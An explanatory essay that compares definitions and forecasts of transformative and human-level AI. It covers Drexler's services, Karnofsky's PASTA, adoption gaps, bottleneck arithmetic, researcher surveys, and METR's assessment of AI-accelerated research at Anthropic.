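Karnofsky defined transformative AI (TAI) by its effects, partly so that the term could include machines that lack many human abilities. A machine could also match people at everything and still change very little. The table gives one case for each combination.

| | Not transformative | Transformative |
|---|---|---|
| **Not human-level** | The AI systems of late 2026, which can't do most manual work and have barely affected world growth | A set of research programs that makes energy and medicine far cheaper but can't run a shop |
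| **Human-level** | A machine that can do any job as well as a person but costs $2 million a year to run | Machines in general use that do every job more cheaply than people and build more machines |

The San Diego academics who think LLMs already have human-level general intelligence would move current systems down a row. But world economic growth is still about 3% a year, so there is no case for moving them to the right.

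The machines in the bottom right are the ones most people imagine, and Trammell and Korinek's models predict much faster growth once they exist. The cases in the top right and bottom left need more argument.

### Transformation without human-level machines

The engineer Eric Drexler described one route in 2019, which he called comprehensive AI services (CAIS). He expected AI to develop as a growing collection of services that each do a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and then stop. Some services help engineers develop new ones, so the collection grows faster as it improves. It could eventually cover almost any task, even though no program in it has general abilities or long-term goals of its own.

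Whether Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) falls short of human level depends on the definition. The 2019 wording of HLMI is based on what machines can do "collectively", so a collection of services that covered over 90% of economically relevant tasks would qualify, though it would still fail any definition that requires a single system. The clearest case of transformative AI that is not human-level is therefore an unfinished collection that is excellent at a few sciences but useless at most other work, since it would meet neither definition.

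Developers now train large general models and apply them to many tasks, which differs from the path Drexler described. But a general model can still work as a set of bounded services, so their approach is weak evidence against his claim that AI could transform society without a single machine that does everything.

Karnofsky later focused on what he called PASTA, a process for automating scientific and technological advancement. PASTA is any AI, whether one system or many, that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. It doesn't need to be able to cut hair or look after a class of six-year-olds. He thinks it would be transformative because of a feedback loop:

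1. For most of history, more people meant more ideas, more ideas meant more resources, and more resources supported more people.
2. The loop weakened when people in richer countries began to have fewer children. Extra resources no longer produced extra people.
3. Developers can copy an AI researcher as many times as their computers allow, so extra resources would again produce extra researchers.
4. Progress could then keep accelerating, as it did over the long run before the loop weakened.

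A machine able to do everything scientists do would have to plan, argue, notice mistakes and either handle equipment or direct people who can. It would therefore seem to be close to human level in mental work, so the gap in ability between PASTA and human-level AI may be small. PASTA could still arrive several years earlier, because it doesn't require robots that can cook or laws that let machines perform surgery.

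### Human-level machines without transformation

A human-level machine that costs $2 million a year to run might replace a few surgeons and executives, but nobody would use it as a receptionist. Even a cheap machine would have little effect if it were scarce. If the world had only enough chips to run a million copies, they would add about 0.03% to a workforce of more than three billion.

Laws could also keep capable machines from being used, for example by requiring a human signature on every prescription. And greater intelligence can't shorten some processes, such as a trial that follows patients for three years.

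Even when a machine is cheap, plentiful and legal, organisations have to change before they can make much use of it. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor stress this in "AI as normal technology", and expect AI to spread as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from swapping a steam engine for an electric motor until they rearranged the whole factory around many small motors. Companies similarly have to turn AI methods into products, learn where they can trust them, and reorganise jobs around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades, with the slowest progress where mistakes are dangerous.

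On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The "diffusion gap" is the time from AGI's arrival until AI actually does half of all knowledge-work jobs. His middle estimates are 2034 for AGI and ten years for the gap, which together would have AI doing half of all knowledge work in about 2044.

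The gap runs from when AI can do 90% of jobs to when employers have adopted it for 50%, so it mixes the speed of progress with the speed of adoption. If AI could do half of jobs by 2028 and employers had adopted it for all of those by 2031, but AI couldn't do 90% until 2034, the gap would be minus three years even though adoption took three years.

Alexander disagrees with the "normal technology" view mainly about whether AI can handle its own adoption. Firms were slow to adopt computers partly because they had to hire technicians, buy specialised software and train their staff. Alexander argues that AGI could do this work itself from the day a company signs the contract. He considers regulation the best argument for a long gap, but points out that it has delayed even the driverless taxi company Waymo by only about five years.

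The evidence so far partly supports each side. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that people have taken up AI faster than they did personal computers, and that at least 700 million use leading systems every week. It also finds that use is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But these figures count people who use AI, so they don't show whether companies have reorganised to use it.

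Alexander also gives even odds that AI will surpass the greatest human experts in 90% of fields within four years of reaching AGI. He therefore expects superhuman AI to arrive before human-level AI has finished spreading. On his estimates, human-level AI without transformation is a temporary stage lasting some years.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Even complete adoption may not be transformative if machines can't do everything. Suppose making a product takes 100 hours of work, and machines do a fraction f of that work instantly while the rest takes as long as before. Each product now takes 100 × (1 − f) hours, so the same people can make at most 1/(1 − f) times as many.

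| Share of work that becomes instant (f) | Hours left out of 100 | Maximum output |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 times as much |
| 90% | 10 | 10 times as much |
| 99% | 1 | 100 times as much |
| 100% | 0 | No limit from human labor |

Going from 90% to 99% multiplies the maximum by ten, as does going from 0% to 90%. At 100% the formula divides by zero, but output would still be finite because something other than human labor, such as energy, land or chips, would limit it.

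The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The fraction counts hours, not tasks.** The insurance adjuster's software did nine tasks out of ten but only 60% of the hours, so the maximum is 2.5 times as much output, not ten.
- **People can move to the work that remains.** If accountants can't retrain as nurses, output rises by less.
- **Nobody can skip or replace the remaining work.** If customers will accept a product without it, output can rise by more.
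- **Nothing else runs short.** More workers on the remaining tasks may need more materials, machines and customers.
- **The automated work really is instant.** If machines do 90% of the work ten times as fast as people, output rises only 5.3 times.

Suppose desk jobs take up 40% of the world's working hours, and the desk-work system can do 95% of that work instantly. That is 38% of all working hours, so world output could rise to at most about 1.6 times its present level.

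The formula limits the level of output but not how fast it grows. If output rose tenfold over about 13 years, it would grow by roughly 20% a year, which is Cotra's lower threshold for TAI, but growth would then slow again. Growth would stay high for longer only if machines did nearly all work, or did work that makes further improvements possible, such as research.

### A survey that asked about shares of tasks

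A single date for "human-level AI" leaves out a lot because the last few percent of tasks matter so much. Gruetzemacher and colleagues therefore asked about several shares of tasks. In the summer of 2018, they approached randomly chosen attendees at two general AI conferences in Stockholm and one conference on human-level AI in Prague. They collected 406 email addresses and received 164 complete responses (40%).

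The questions were about "human tasks", meaning all the distinct tasks that people are currently paid to do. The median respondent thought that AI could feasibly do 21.5% of these tasks already, and would be able to do 40% in five years and 60% in ten.

Respondents then gave the number of years until a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI could do a given share of tasks at least as well as a typical person. For "narrow" AI, many separate systems could do the tasks between them. "Broad" AI had to be a single system. These are the median answers:

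| What AI can do | Years to a 10% chance | Years to a 50% chance | Years to a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of tasks, narrow | 5 | 10 | 28.5 |
| 90% of tasks, narrow | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% of tasks, broad | 15 | 32.5 | 60 |
| 99% of tasks, narrow | 25 | 50 | 99 |
| 99% of tasks, broad | 30 | 50 | 100 |

Respondents expected going from 90% to 99% of tasks to take another 25 years, as long as reaching 90%. This is evidence against explaining the weak link between HLMI dates and the share of tasks by saying that researchers expect the last tenth to follow quickly. It makes it more likely that people who see only one definition don't read it closely. However, seeing the shares in rising order may have encouraged respondents to spread out their dates.

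Respondents also expected a collection of narrow systems, like Drexler's services, to be able to do 90% of tasks seven and a half years before any single system could. For 99% of tasks, the median answers for the two were the same, but the combined forecasts differed by six years.

Attendees of the Prague conference gave earlier dates than other respondents and were more certain of them, much like the AGI enthusiasts in Müller and Bostrom's survey. Fifteen respondents gave answers that the researchers counted as "never" for 99% of tasks, and five of them also did so for 50%.

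### Why forecasters now ask about AI research

Many forecasters now try to predict when AI will automate AI research, instead of when it will reach human level. The main reason is a possible feedback loop, like Karnofsky's, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that this could compress many years of progress into months. If so, the timing of later AI milestones would largely depend on when AI research is automated.

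AI research also avoids most of the obstacles that keep capable AI from having an effect. It needs few robots and no licence, and the companies that build the systems also use them, so new abilities should be put to use quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* identifies the degree to which AI speeds up AI research as the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in ability. It also warns that outsiders would find this hard to measure and that companies may be reluctant to share the figures.

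Forecasters have defined several intermediate milestones. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo directs, uses the "automated coder", an AI system that could do all the coding at a leading AI company. It would not have to choose the experiments or judge the results. The group expects progress to speed up as AI takes over those tasks too.

Within the group, Kokotajlo has given earlier dates than his colleague Eli Lifland. In November 2026, Mother Jones quoted Kokotajlo as saying that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining loop in which AI systems design ever better successors. In the group's account, the automated coder comes before the explosion, so his statement implies that it will arrive by 2027 at the latest. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR published a simpler model, based on the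 group's, in which AI does 99% of AI research and development in about 2032.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

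AI agents that can carry out research tasks may still fail at most of them. In November OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report (2026) on its agents' performance, and the Russian news site ixbt.com gives the figures in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Staff also said that the key ideas behind OpenAI's recent models still came mostly from people.

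### Interviews with 25 researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed researchers about this milestone in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 people, 25 of whom agreed to interviews of 40 to 60 minutes. Eleven of the 25 worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

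Seventeen of the 25 researchers described a similar path, in which AI would first speed up programming, then handle parts of a research project by itself, and finally run whole projects. They disagreed about what would happen next and how soon, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

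That figure is weak evidence about AI researchers as a whole. Field and colleagues recruited partly from authors who had written about self-improving AI and partly through personal recommendations, so their participants had probably thought about the subject more than most researchers. The study also used a loose definition, under which AI only has to "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models. By late 2026, systems at OpenAI and Anthropic plausibly met that definition but were far from replacing the research staff.

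Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer about release, ten expected companies to keep research-capable models to themselves, four expected public release, and the others thought it would vary. Many participants expected companies to want to preserve their lead, or to prefer using scarce computing power for their own research. This is a problem for any definition that relies on a public demonstration, including Metaculus's, because a system could meet every condition inside a company months before anyone outside could check.

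### METR's report on Anthropic

Four researchers from METR, which measures time horizons, had rare access to Anthropic. They spent eleven weeks there, interviewing staff and studying internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026.

METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, this index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The blogger thezvi quotes the findings at length in *AI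 R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, though with a great deal of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If progress is exactly twice as fast, that estimate implies that AI alone would have made it 1.8 times as fast. Most of the gain comes from AI assisting people rather than working alone.

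Cotra, who now works at METR but did not work on the report, argues that doubling the pace takes far more than twice the labor. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. A model's ability depends on training compute and on how efficiently researchers' methods use it. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. She widens this to 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.
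2. To improve methods, researchers need both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress varies with the square root of labor. Making methods improve 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labor.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more labor still. She arrives at about ten times as much.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model gave a similar figure, saying that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR regards these answers, which came from informal polls, as very weak evidence.

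Cotra's square root also allows more growth than the bottleneck formula does. If half of the research process is waiting for experiments and nothing can shorten the wait, making everything else instant only doubles the pace. Under the square-root rule, a hundredfold increase in labor would make methods improve ten times as fast. Much of the disagreement over an intelligence explosion is about which of these is closer to the truth. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times and isn't confident in that finding.

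### What Anthropic removed, and what critics said

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said revealing what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster.

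thezvi infers that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public figures do. That may be so, but METR itself says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much". It also questions METR's independence, because METR needs the company's cooperation and one of the report's authors received a job offer from Anthropic during the project. The author declined it, and METR doesn't take money from AI companies.

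METR acknowledges that the index itself may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The result also depends on which models are included. Anthropic's earlier published figure of 1.7 left out the newest unreleased models. According to the blog Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from every developer, and ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other methods of analysis.

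OpenAI's figures are more modest. Its own version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, while Epoch's estimate for the leading models since late 2024 is 14. OpenAI's rate is only 17% higher, even though agents now do eleven times as much work per OpenAI researcher. The comparison probably understates the change, because the two periods overlap and Epoch's figure therefore includes some of the recent progress. Still, a small difference is what we would expect if people or experiments were limiting the pace of research.

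There is good evidence that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but much weaker evidence that it has doubled the pace. Doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra describes it, sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at twice the company's earlier best sustained rate of progress, where the cause is plausibly AI. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic has told investors only that it "may imminently" do so. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but thinks those models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

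None of this makes Anthropic's models human-level or transformative. A company's models can improve twice as fast on tests while they still can't do physical tasks such as changing a bandage, and while the world economy grows at its usual rate.

### What the famous forecasts are about

The best-known dates for advanced AI concern quite different events:

| Forecast | What has to happen | Central date |
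|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion | 2027 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher works under human supervision | March 2028 (a target) |
| Kwa's model, February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system meets four test conditions | October 2032 |
| Alexander | AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 |
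| ESPAI 2024, HLMI | Machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Most of a panel agrees that AGI exists, if it ever does | 2050 |
| Cotra's 2020 model | Developers can afford to train a transformative model | 2052 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues, 2018 | AI could do 99% of paid tasks as well as a typical person | 2068 |
| ESPAI 2024, full automation of labor | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |

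None of these, not even Cotra's, is a forecast of when AI will have changed society. Anyone who quotes one of the dates as the year of mass unemployment or explosive growth is adding their own assumption about adoption.

Readers also add conditions that the forecasters did not set. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* says that ESPAI's date for full automation of labor "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", but the survey asked respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. This mistake makes the late date look like a forecast of slow adoption and hides the conflict between the survey's two answers about AI capability.

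Comparing dates directly can also make people who agree appear to disagree. Someone could consistently expect AI to automate AI research by 2032, do 90% of paid tasks by 2040 and do half of all knowledge work by 2045. If three people who held this view each quoted a different one of those dates, they would seem to disagree by up to 13 years.

The gap between one person's dates for automated AI research and human-level machines shows whether they expect a bottleneck between the two. Someone who expects automated AI research in 2027 but human-level machines only in 2050 must believe that something, such as a shortage of chips or the difficulty of building robots, will hold progress back for 23 years. A gap of a year or less implies that they expect no such bottleneck.

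The date that matters also depends on the reader's concern. A commenter on AI Impacts' summary of the 2023 survey argues that forecasts of HLMI and full automation are of little use for predicting when AI could become dangerous, because a system might be able to kill everyone before it could do every job. A school planning its courses, by contrast, needs to know when employers will stop hiring people for a particular kind of work, which could be long after machines can do it.
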